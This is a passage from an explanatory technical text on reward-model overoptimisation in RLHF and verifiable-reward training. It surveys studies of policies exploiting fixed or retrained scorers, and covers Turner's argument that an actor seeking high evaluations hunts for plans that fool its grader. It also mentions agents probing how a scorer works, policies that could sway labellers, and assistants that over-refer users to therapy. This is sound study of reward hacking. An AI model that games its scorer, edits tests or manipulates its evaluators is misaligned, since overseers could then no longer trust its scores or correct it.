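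"Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning" tests ATAC on a standard collection of logs from simulated robots, where a score of 100 is roughly expert level. The table compares ATAC's scores on four of the 24 logs with those of conservative Q-learning (CQL), another pessimistic method.

| Log | Behaviour policy | ATAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed-quality replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 48.6 |
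| Walker2d, mixed-quality replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 32.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | −0.1 | 3.9 | 35.4 |
| Robot hand with a pen, human data | 207.8 | 53.1 | 37.5 |

ATAC outperformed most competing methods overall, but Cheng and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each log by testing the trained policies in the simulator, which a hospital could not safely do. On Hopper, ATAC improved on the behaviour policy at almost every $\beta$ they tried, so the choice may matter less than it does for other methods. Neither ATAC nor any competing method matched the behaviour policy on any of the eight logs from human demonstrations or imitations of them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor could not represent the behaviour that produced these logs, and so could not fall back on copying it.

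## Fixed reward models and the policies that exploit them

A critic that keeps training can lower a prediction that is too high, but a fixed reward model can't. In basic RLHF, developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so an answer that it overrates stays overrated throughout training. Although the reward model isn't trained against the policy, the policy can still end up worse than it began, because training it to score highly also favors answers that the reward model overrates.

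### How selection favours errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the generator writes $n$ answers and we keep the one with the highest score. Suppose true quality $U$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is $S=U+Z$, where the error $Z$ has the same distribution and is independent of $U$. The error averages 0 over all answers, but 1.77 for the highest-scoring of 100. That answer is chosen partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it, and in this example the two contribute equally on average.

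Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal errors. If quality and error both average 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid S=s]=\frac{\text{Var}(U)}{\text{Var}(U)+\text{Var}(Z)}\,s$$

If quality and error have equal variances, half of any gain in the score is, on average, an improvement in true quality. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, the share falls to a fifth. Average true quality still rises with the score, so errors of this kind make selection less useful without making it harmful.

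Selection does harm when the reward model makes its largest errors on bad answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the reward model and gets a score of 10, although its true quality is −5. The other answers are as before. The table shows the averages for the winning answer.

| Answers sampled | Score without the flaw | True quality without the flaw | Score with the flaw | True quality with the flaw |
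|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 3.51 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −2.32 |

With 10 samples, there is a 1% chance that at least one triggers the flaw. With 1,000 samples the chance is 63%, and the flawed answer gets the highest score whenever it appears. The score rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to detect that quality peaked at around 50 samples. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would barely help, since only 1 in 1,000 triggers the flaw.

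Once a policy happens to write a flawed answer a few times and receives a high reward for it, reinforcement learning makes that answer more common. Similarly, an actor trained to maximise a critic's output comes to favour actions that the critic overrates.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Tracking true quality with human labels would have cost too much, so they defined it as the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then took a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on example answers and optimised it against one of the smaller reward models, using the gold model only to track the true quality of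 its answers.

They measure the amount of optimisation by how far the policy has moved from its starting point, $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\text{init}})}$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so it is 3.6 for 100 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold score, relative to the initial policy, follows a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

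The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ makes the early gain faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decline start earlier.

The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which is a divergence of $d^2=6.25$, or about 1,400 samples. The gain returns to zero at a divergence of 25, which takes about 200 billion samples, so the compute needed for sampling limits the damage in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the policy can keep moving as long as training continues. Its curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

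Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, so the best evidence for them is a successful prediction. They chose the best-of-$n$ curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they ran 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinite slope. They also failed to find a formula that fitted the small reward model's own score well, which is the only score developers can see outside an experiment like this one.

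Larger reward models gave higher peaks, and the policy could move further before reaching them. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted all sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect on the peak. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$ and raises its height from 1.4 to 1.8.

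Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

**Policy size.** A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between the two scores, which suggests that the more capable policy did not find the reward model's errors sooner. Results from only two sizes, both far smaller than current models, are weak evidence about what a much stronger policy would do. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold once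 a model can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

Developers add a KL penalty partly to keep the policy away from answers that the reward model can't score accurately. In these experiments, however, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would have. At a given distance, it also raised the score from the small reward model with no measurable gain in the gold score, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

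The mathematics of the penalty suggests why it can't do more. If $\beta$ is now the price of moving, as in the RLHF objective, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The higher an answer's score, the more likely the answer becomes, even when the reward model scored it wrongly. In the example with the flaw, the best policy at $\beta=1$ gives the flawed answer 89% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 3 reduces this to 2%, but it also reduces the ordinary answers' improvement over the reference model's from 1 to 0.33.

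Reinforcement learning also diverged far more than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same result, so a divergence that is safe for one method isn't a guide for the other. The two methods look more alike if we plot the gold score against the small reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of each curve to different errors. Independent noise, as in the first example above, makes the reward model's score overstate the early gain. They attribute most of the later decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores well after the added length has stopped helping. The frozen discriminator in Chi and colleagues' distillation experiments failed in this way when the student's answers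 grew to 1,300 tokens.

The experiment also uses a gold model in place of human labellers, so it leaves out any difference between what the labels reward and what people want, such as when a labeller prefers an answer that only looks correct. Because the gold model and the small ones share an architecture, they may share some errors, which would make overoptimisation look milder than it is.

### Later scaling studies

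DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that they still overoptimize, using GPT-4's comparisons with human-written answers to measure quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but didn't stop quality from declining, and may have made the decline worse. So a policy trained on a fixed list of answers can still learn the wrong pattern and overapply it, even though it has no scorer to query.

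Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early rise in the curves and supply the formula for data that Gao and colleagues lacked. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developers have $M$ comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. They prove that a policy within a divergence of $K$ from a reference policy that ignores quality can gain at most

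$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ comes from an inequality that holds for every positive $t$:

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Since $d=\sqrt K$, this minimum is linear in $d$, like the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

The limit from $M$ exists because a comparison gives information only about the answers in it. The data contain at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy can at best pick the best of these. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly with the number of draws. If $2pM$ is 1,000, doubling the limit would take about a trillion suitable answers. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the divergence budget grow roughly as $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger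 one risks overoptimisation.

The formula was tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than formulas in which the gain grows in proportion to the amount of data or its square root.

The theorem limits how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't predict the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. It assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so one answer's quality gives no information about another's. Real reward models generalise using features such as length or tone, which lets them score new answers but also means that one wrongly learned association can affect the scores of thousands of answers.

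### Errors that repeat

For mathematics and programming, the fixed scorer is often a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. Training against such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These checkers also make mistakes. For example, a test suite may accept a program that works only on the visible tests.

Suppose a checker accepts correct answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, with an independent random draw for each verdict. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. Reinforcement learning scores many answers, so the noise averages out and the policy still learns to answer correctly. It learns more slowly because the gap between the two averages is 0.7, instead of 1 with a perfect checker. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the noise does not average out because each answer is scored only once.

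Now suppose that the checker's only error is that it always accepts one particular wrong answer. That answer gets the same reward as the correct one every time, so averaging over more samples doesn't remove the error. The checker's overall error rate may be tiny, but this matters little if the policy finds that answer.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that systematic errors in a checker can harm training more than noise does. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites Plesner and colleagues, who found that up to 20% noise in a checker left performance within one point of clean training. It also cites Egashira and colleagues, who found that systematic errors delayed training, stalled it or made it collapse, depending on which errors the checker made.

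Li and colleagues then asked whether it matters how many prompts share an error. They gave a very small language model, with about 100,000 parameters, the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. An answer is any two-digit string from 00 to 99, so they could calculate the exact probability of every answer without sampling. The checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong string per problem. In one version, each problem has its own wrong string, and in another, all 64 share one. The checker makes the same number of errors in both.

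Before reinforcement learning, the model answered correctly 44.1% of the time. Its hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 12.8% because its earlier training included a few examples of the wrong strings. When each problem had its own wrong string, reinforcement learning cut the hack fraction to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When all problems shared one wrong string, the hack fraction rose to 16.0% and accuracy rose to 84.0%.

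The final hack fraction averaged 16.0% across ten runs but ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. Only half of the runs ended with a higher hack fraction than the original model. The increase was much clearer in other training setups. The table shows changes in the hack fraction in percentage points. Adam is a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

| Training setup | Wrong string accepted on one problem | Same wrong string accepted on all 64 |
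|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate chosen by the checker's reward | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, learning rate of 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with eight samples per problem | −10.3 | +66.3 |

With plain gradient steps, the model trained on a fully shared error eventually gave only the wrong string, and its accuracy fell to zero. At Adam's two highest learning rates, hacking rose even when each problem had its own wrong string. More sharing led to more hacking at every learning rate where training converged, but whether the model ended above or below its original level depended on the step size.

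The explanation lies in the parameters that the problems share. Take the string 37, which is never a correct answer here, and suppose that the policy passes 60% of the time on every problem. With this average as the baseline, an accepted answer counts as 0.4 and a rejected one as −0.6. If the policy is equally likely to write 37 on every problem and a share $u$ of the problems accept it, the average push on 37 is

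$$0.4u-0.6(1-u)=u-0.6$$

Training therefore makes 37 more common only if 37 passes on more than 60% of the problems. As the policy improves, its pass rate rises and so does this threshold. The threshold also depends on where the model tends to write 37, because problems where it never writes 37 don't make that answer more or less common. Li and colleagues derive a more general version of this rule but note that it covers only one of several effects of similar size, so it indicates a direction and not a precise threshold.

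To test the explanation, they gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that rejections on one problem could no longer affect another. The number of problems sharing an error then stopped making a noticeable difference. The separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy even when all 64 checkers accepted the same string.

The experiment also includes a case where a KL penalty does harm. Under the best penalised policy, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model gives the correct answer eight times as often as an accepted wrong one, so does the best penalised policy. When each problem had its own wrong string, a strong penalty ($\beta=0.3$) preserved the original hack fraction, which training would otherwise have reduced, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

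Li and colleagues' most useful result for developers is a comparison of two patches that removed the same number of errors from a checker they built. The checker had one wrong string shared by all problems and another specific to each problem. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared string and 90.9% after removing the specific ones. At the higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points. The checker's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so developers could not have used that reward or a count of errors to choose the better patch.

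These results come from a tiny model whose errors the experimenters planted, and an error counted as shared only if it meant accepting exactly the same string. A large language model might instead repeat a general trick, such as editing the test file, which would work on nearly every programming task. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking and others don't, but they haven't tested the idea on large models.

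### Wanting a high score

In these experiments, a policy can exploit its reward model without knowing that the reward model exists, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Alex Turner, 2022) makes an argument about what a trained system wants, which is a separate question.

Turner considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. Suppose designers who want diamonds build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and succeed in making an actor that wants its plans to get high evaluations. This actor doesn't want diamonds. If some plan would fool the grader into predicting an enormous number, the actor prefers it to any plan that really makes diamonds, and it will use all its intelligence to look for such a plan.

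The actor and the grader conflict even when the grader is fixed. The grader's designers must make it robust to every plan the actor could generate, while the actor searches for plans that defeat it. Turner cites a principle against building systems whose parts work against each other, like a toaster with a small refrigerator inside. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter.

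His alternative is a system that values the goal itself. He imagines a mother who can choose what her son will care about. A son who cares about her evaluation of how hard he works has a reason to deceive her. If he instead cares about working hard, he may still misjudge which plan is best, but he has no reason to seek out plans he would misjudge.

The argument doesn't apply to every grader. If a grader gives 1 to a single plan that the designers wrote and 0 to all others, there is nothing to exploit. The danger comes when the designers want a good plan they could not have specified, because the grader must then judge plans nobody anticipated.

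Turner explicitly excludes grading during training from his argument. If designers reward a robot whenever it touches a diamond, the reward changes how the robot makes decisions, but it doesn't follow that the robot will want reward. Two policies can behave identically throughout training, with one writing long answers out of habit and the other writing them to get a high score from a scorer that favours length. If the scorer then began to penalise length and neither policy was trained further, the first would keep writing long answers, while the second would switch to short ones once it learned of the change.

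Overoptimisation curves record only scores, so they can't distinguish these two policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed motivated mainly by learning how the scorer worked, although they were not being trained at the time.

Several people objected that systems with values of their own can also be fooled. The commenter tailcalled suggested that the hard-working boy might read about neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distractions. Turner agreed that such a boy could make a terrible mistake, and gave a similar answer when Wei Dai pointed out that people fall for scams and cults. Turner claims only that these people aren't looking for ways to be fooled, whereas an actor that wants high evaluations is.

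Rohin Shah made the most developed objection in the discussion of Turner's post. He argued that any method has to use information from people about what is good, and that it can go wrong in passing that information on. He asked why the mother wouldn't end up with a son who values difficult challenges instead of hard work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Likewise, if designers mistook a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewarded a robot for producing it, the robot could come to value pictures of diamonds. It would pursue them as effectively as Turner's actor pursues high evaluations, even though it would have no grader to deceive.

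Shah also argues that a grader only needs to be good enough that the particular actor it grades can't exploit its remaining errors. He thinks a perfect grader and perfectly instilled values are both unrealistic, and that it isn't obvious which approach would work better in practice.

Turner replies that the two approaches aren't equally demanding. He argues that values can be somewhat wrong and still lead to good outcomes, whereas a single plan that the grader greatly overrates can be enough to cause disaster. He adds that an AI that truly cares about diamonds gives the designers diamonds, while an actor that wants high evaluations doesn't, even if its grader cares about diamonds. Shah objects that this last comparison assumes the hardest step, getting the AI to care about diamonds.

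Shah and Turner disagree less about near-term training than about theory. Shah expects most AI systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals, even if developers use elaborate methods to evaluate them during training, and Turner agrees that such methods would produce direct goals. In that case, the scorer's errors matter mainly because they affect what the policy learns. Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that training can succeed without a robust grader. Gao and colleagues' results give this some support, because policies improved for a while under imperfect reward models. But the results also support Shah's concern, because with enough training the same reward models made the policies worse, regardless of the policies' goals.

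## Reward models retrained on the policy's outputs

Developers can correct a reward model's errors by labelling the policy's current answers and retraining the reward model on them. Iterative RLHF repeats this in rounds. Developers usually fit the reward model to people's comparisons from the current and earlier rounds, then train the policy against it and collect the next comparisons from the policy's new answers. In the methods below, each policy update treats the current reward model as fixed and ignores how the policy's answers will change the next one.

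In each round, the reward model is trained to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. Both answers in a comparison usually come from the policy, and people may prefer either. Adding 1 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so scoring the policy higher or lower overall does not reduce it. The reward model's objective is accuracy, because its loss falls only when it predicts people's choices better.

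### Why accuracy works against exploits

Training a policy against a reward model can make the reward model's rare errors common enough to label. The reward model in the earlier example gives a flawed answer a score of 10, although its true quality is −5. The reference model writes this answer once in 1,000 times, so about two in 1,000 comparisons of its answers include the flaw. The best policy against this reward model at $\beta=1$ writes it 89% of the time. If people now compare 1,000 pairs of the policy's answers, about 196 pairs contain one flawed answer and one ordinary one. The reward model predicts that people will choose the flawed answer in over 99% of these pairs. If their choices follow true quality, they choose it in under 1%. The loss on these pairs is then large, so refitting the reward model lowers the flawed answer's score.

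The effect on ordinary answers is milder. The reward model overrates half of those the reference model writes but 84% of those the trained policy writes, because training favours answers with inflated scores. New labels therefore mostly correct scores that are too high. An accuracy objective gives equal reward for correcting scores that are too low, but the policy writes underrated answers less and less often, so people seldom compare them.

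The correction also depends on variety in the policy's outputs. A comparison between two flawed answers gives no information about how bad the flaw is. If the policy wrote the flawed answer 99.9% of the time, only about two pairs in 1,000 would compare it with an ordinary answer.

Once the reward model scores the flawed answer correctly, the best policy produces it fewer than three times in a million. The next round's comparisons will almost certainly not include it, so a reward model trained from scratch on only those comparisons could overrate it again.

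### Early experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loop to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, before it was applied to chatbots. The policy trained on predicted rewards while people compared clips of its behaviour lasting one or two seconds and the reward predictor trained on all the comparisons so far. The predictor was an average of several networks, and people mostly saw pairs of clips on which those networks disagreed.

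Christiano and colleagues also tested offline predictors, which received all their comparisons at the beginning of training. For both the online and offline versions, a program compared the clips using the task's true reward, so the labels were equally accurate. Both versions generally received the same number of labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, but the offline labels covered only early behaviour.

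The offline predictors did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the two sides repeated the same volley endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the predictor had captured only part of the true reward, because the policy encountered different situations as it learned. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so its clips probably show many lost points and few won ones.

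Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the loop to chat assistants, training new reward models and policies about once a week. They had seen the need for it in an experiment with two reward models, each trained on half of their comparisons. When they trained a policy against one model, the two models' scores agreed at first, but the other model later gave lower scores than the one used for training. They attributed this gap to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers. The latest policy could supply such answers for people to compare.

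To check that fresh answers helped, they trained two policies with the same settings, each using a reward model trained on the same amount of data. The first reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers by the original models. The second learned from an even mixture of those answers, answers picked by best-of-$n$ sampling, and answers from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. More data can't explain the gain, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the policies' answers from that of best-of-$n$ sampling.

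Later comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model matched people's choices on 74% of comparisons between the original models' answers, 70% for best-of-$n$ answers and 67% for answers from trained policies. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies still didn't match the reward models' predictions. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

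### Four rounds of RLHF

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what developers should carry over from one round of RLHF to the next. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large gold reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as true quality. It had 7 billion parameters, compared with 410 million for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the trained reward models. Each of the four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

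In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. When each round's policy started from the original fine-tuned model, the gold score stayed positive at high divergences by the fourth round, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. But a reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first round's reward model. Both had the same amount of data, so the improvement must come from which answers the labels covered. A sample of the same size from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Most of the remaining advantage of keeping everything is therefore probably due to having up to four times as many comparisons, and forgetting old exploits seems to have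 mattered little here. In RARO, by contrast, the policy cycled through old tricks when the critic had no stored answers.

Averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models trained so far did no better overall than using the latest one. With the larger reward models, taking the average or the minimum of their scores came close to the results of keeping all the comparisons.

Restarting the policy each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model, with comparisons chosen in the same way, improved every round. A better reward model alone does not repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged, because the policy's answers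 have lost the variety that reinforcement learning needs. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. It is unclear how far this applies to large models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Wolf and colleagues may therefore have started with too little data and seen larger early gains than a developer with more data would. Their gold model is also more consistent than people are.

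### Cooper

Most developers can't collect human labels at every training step, but in mathematics a program can check the answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) uses such a program to update the reward model throughout training. The method is based on the observation that the program is much more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. On 1,098 labelled answers, the checker Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. It rejected 738, of which 204 were also correct, since it often fails to extract answers in an unusual format.

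Cooper's reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer. Each training step has two parts:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem. The reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. For each problem, Cooper picks one answer that the checker accepts. A second language model, a copy of the untrained policy, rewrites it into a wrong answer of similar length, and Cooper tries again if the checker accepts the result. The reward model then trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

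The wrong answers in this training are synthetic, so if the policy discovers an exploit, Cooper doesn't include that exploit in the reward model's training as a wrong answer. The training may still help, because the two answers in a pair are alike in length and often in style, which pushes the reward model to rely on correctness. But Cooper skips the reward model's update for a problem when the checker accepts none of the 16 answers, so the reward model would stop being updated if the policy switched entirely to wrong answers.

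Hong and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, on 10,000 problems. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests, recalculated from the individual scores.

| Reward during training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.57% | 38.50% |
| Static reward model | 29.17% | 24.80% |
| Checker alone | 57.48% | 42.19% |
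| Cooper | 58.02% | 42.69% |

Two of the averages in *Cooper* are wrong. It gives 38.91% for Qwen with the static reward model, but the five scores in that row (30.78, 72.04, 29.70, 1.43 and 11.89) average 29.17%. It also gives 54.93% for the untrained Qwen model, whose scores average 54.57%. With the corrected averages, Qwen's collapse under the static reward model is about 25 points, not the 16 that Hong and colleagues claim.

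At around step 120, the static reward model's scores jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy on one of the tests fell, which is a clear case of reward hacking. Under Cooper, the scores stayed at about 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

Cooper's lead over the checker is much smaller. On Qwen, Cooper beats the static reward model by 28.9 points, but the checker alone, which uses no learned scorer, beats that model by 28.3. The updated reward model adds 0.54 points over the checker on Qwen and 0.50 on Llama. Hong and colleagues give no range across training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. When they rounded Cooper's rewards to 0 or 1, like the checker's, its lead over the checker on Qwen fell to 0.38 points.

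The Cooper paper also doesn't test a reward model trained in advance on the same kind of pairs and then kept fixed. Without that control, we can't tell whether Cooper avoids the collapse because its reward model keeps changing or because the pairs contain information that the original training data lacked.

Hong and colleagues describe Cooper as replacing an adversarial dynamic with a "co-evolutionary" one. The term is accurate in that the policy and reward model both train in every step, but they do not share an objective. The reward model's loss falls when it separates correct answers from corrupted ones, and giving the policy a high score does not reduce that loss.

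### Dynalize

Counselling and fiction have no equivalent of Math-Verify. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model fixed for such tasks and change the reward around it. In their method, Dynalize, the reward at training step $t$ is

$$r_t(y)=r_\phi(y)-0.5\,n_t(y)$$

where $n_t(y)$ is the number of active penalties that apply to the answer. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for faults that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time, written as a short description, and needs examples from at least two prompts. A smaller language model checks every answer against the list. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers triggers it any longer.

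Dynalize's penalties can only lower scores, so unlike a retrained reward model, it can't raise the score of an answer that the reward model underrates. Like retraining, it depends on variety in the policy's answers. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group have the same fault, subtracting 0.5 from each leaves their advantages unchanged. This almost never happens when 60% of answers have the fault, but it happens for about 85% of prompts when 99% do.

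Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each task. For counselling, the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the external test, MindEval, rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6. For fiction, the reward model was trained on readers' preferences between stories, and the external test scores stories out of 100.

| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Fiction, best | Fiction, final |
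|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model and penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, quality peaked and then declined while the score kept rising. The penalties postponed the decline and also raised peak quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. Dynalize penalises particular faults and leaves the policy free to change in other ways.

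Many of the faults are harmless in a single answer but become tiresome when repeated across thousands. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. It rose the same way under Dynalize until a penalty for that opening was added to the list. Without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

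The language model that wrote the penalties also judged both external tests, which could favour Dynalize. Two other language models rated the same counselling conversations, and both gave Dynalize a lead at least as large. Baldo and colleagues report no human ratings.

### New behaviour and new labels

In Christiano and colleagues' offline runs, perfect labels on old behaviour were not enough. Baldo and colleagues instead retrained the counselling reward model on new behaviour, without new human labels. They built about 15,000 pairs from the answers collected during training. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 examples and trained a new policy against the resulting reward model.

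The policy hacked the new reward model too. Its MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the penalties Dynalize produced with the new reward model differed from the earlier ones. This suggests that retraining removed many of the known exploits and that the policy learned others.

Baldo and colleagues conclude that developers need to find and penalise exploits during training. But they retrained the reward model only once and then froze it, while Wolf and colleagues' policies kept improving for about three rounds. They also used a language model's list of faults and the old reward model's scores, rather than psychologists' comparisons, to decide which answer in each new pair was better, so an error that the list missed could pass into the new reward model. Fresh labels from psychologists might have revealed some of those errors.

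Ordinary tests of a reward model would not have predicted these results. Retraining changed the counselling reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Cooper's reward model scored 89.42% on a standard test before reinforcement learning, and a policy trained against that version collapsed. The continually updated version, which prevented the collapse, stayed at about 89.7%. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a reward model's accuracy on such tests may not match its usefulness in reinforcement learning.

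Some methods called "online" receive no new outside signal. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Dong, Xiong and colleagues describe an open-source recipe for groups that can't afford continual human feedback. They train a preference model on public datasets and use it to label the policy's new answers in every round. The policy learns from comparisons of its own current answers, which they say is widely reported to work much better than learning from a fixed dataset. But the preference model is a fixed scorer, so if it overrates an exploit, it repeats the mistake in every new comparison that includes that exploit.

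Even human labels may lack the information needed to train the policy. Early in Bai and colleagues' project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Crowdworkers had collected the data on harmful behaviour by trying to provoke the assistant and then picking the more harmful of two replies. The reward model learned from this what to avoid but not what makes an excellent reply to a difficult request, so stock responses scored highly. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead.

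Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on a new, hidden form of reward hacking. Whether the exploit can last depends on how people label the policy's outputs. If they recognise it, the next round's comparisons count against it. If they prefer it, as the reward model does, each round makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking and raises its measured accuracy.

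## When the policy anticipates how the reward model will change

Developers could train the policy to take the reward model's next refit into account, instead of treating the current reward model as fixed during each policy update. Overrated answers would then earn the policy less reward, because their scores will fall once people have labelled them. But the policy could also gain reward by influencing how people label.

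### Who moves first

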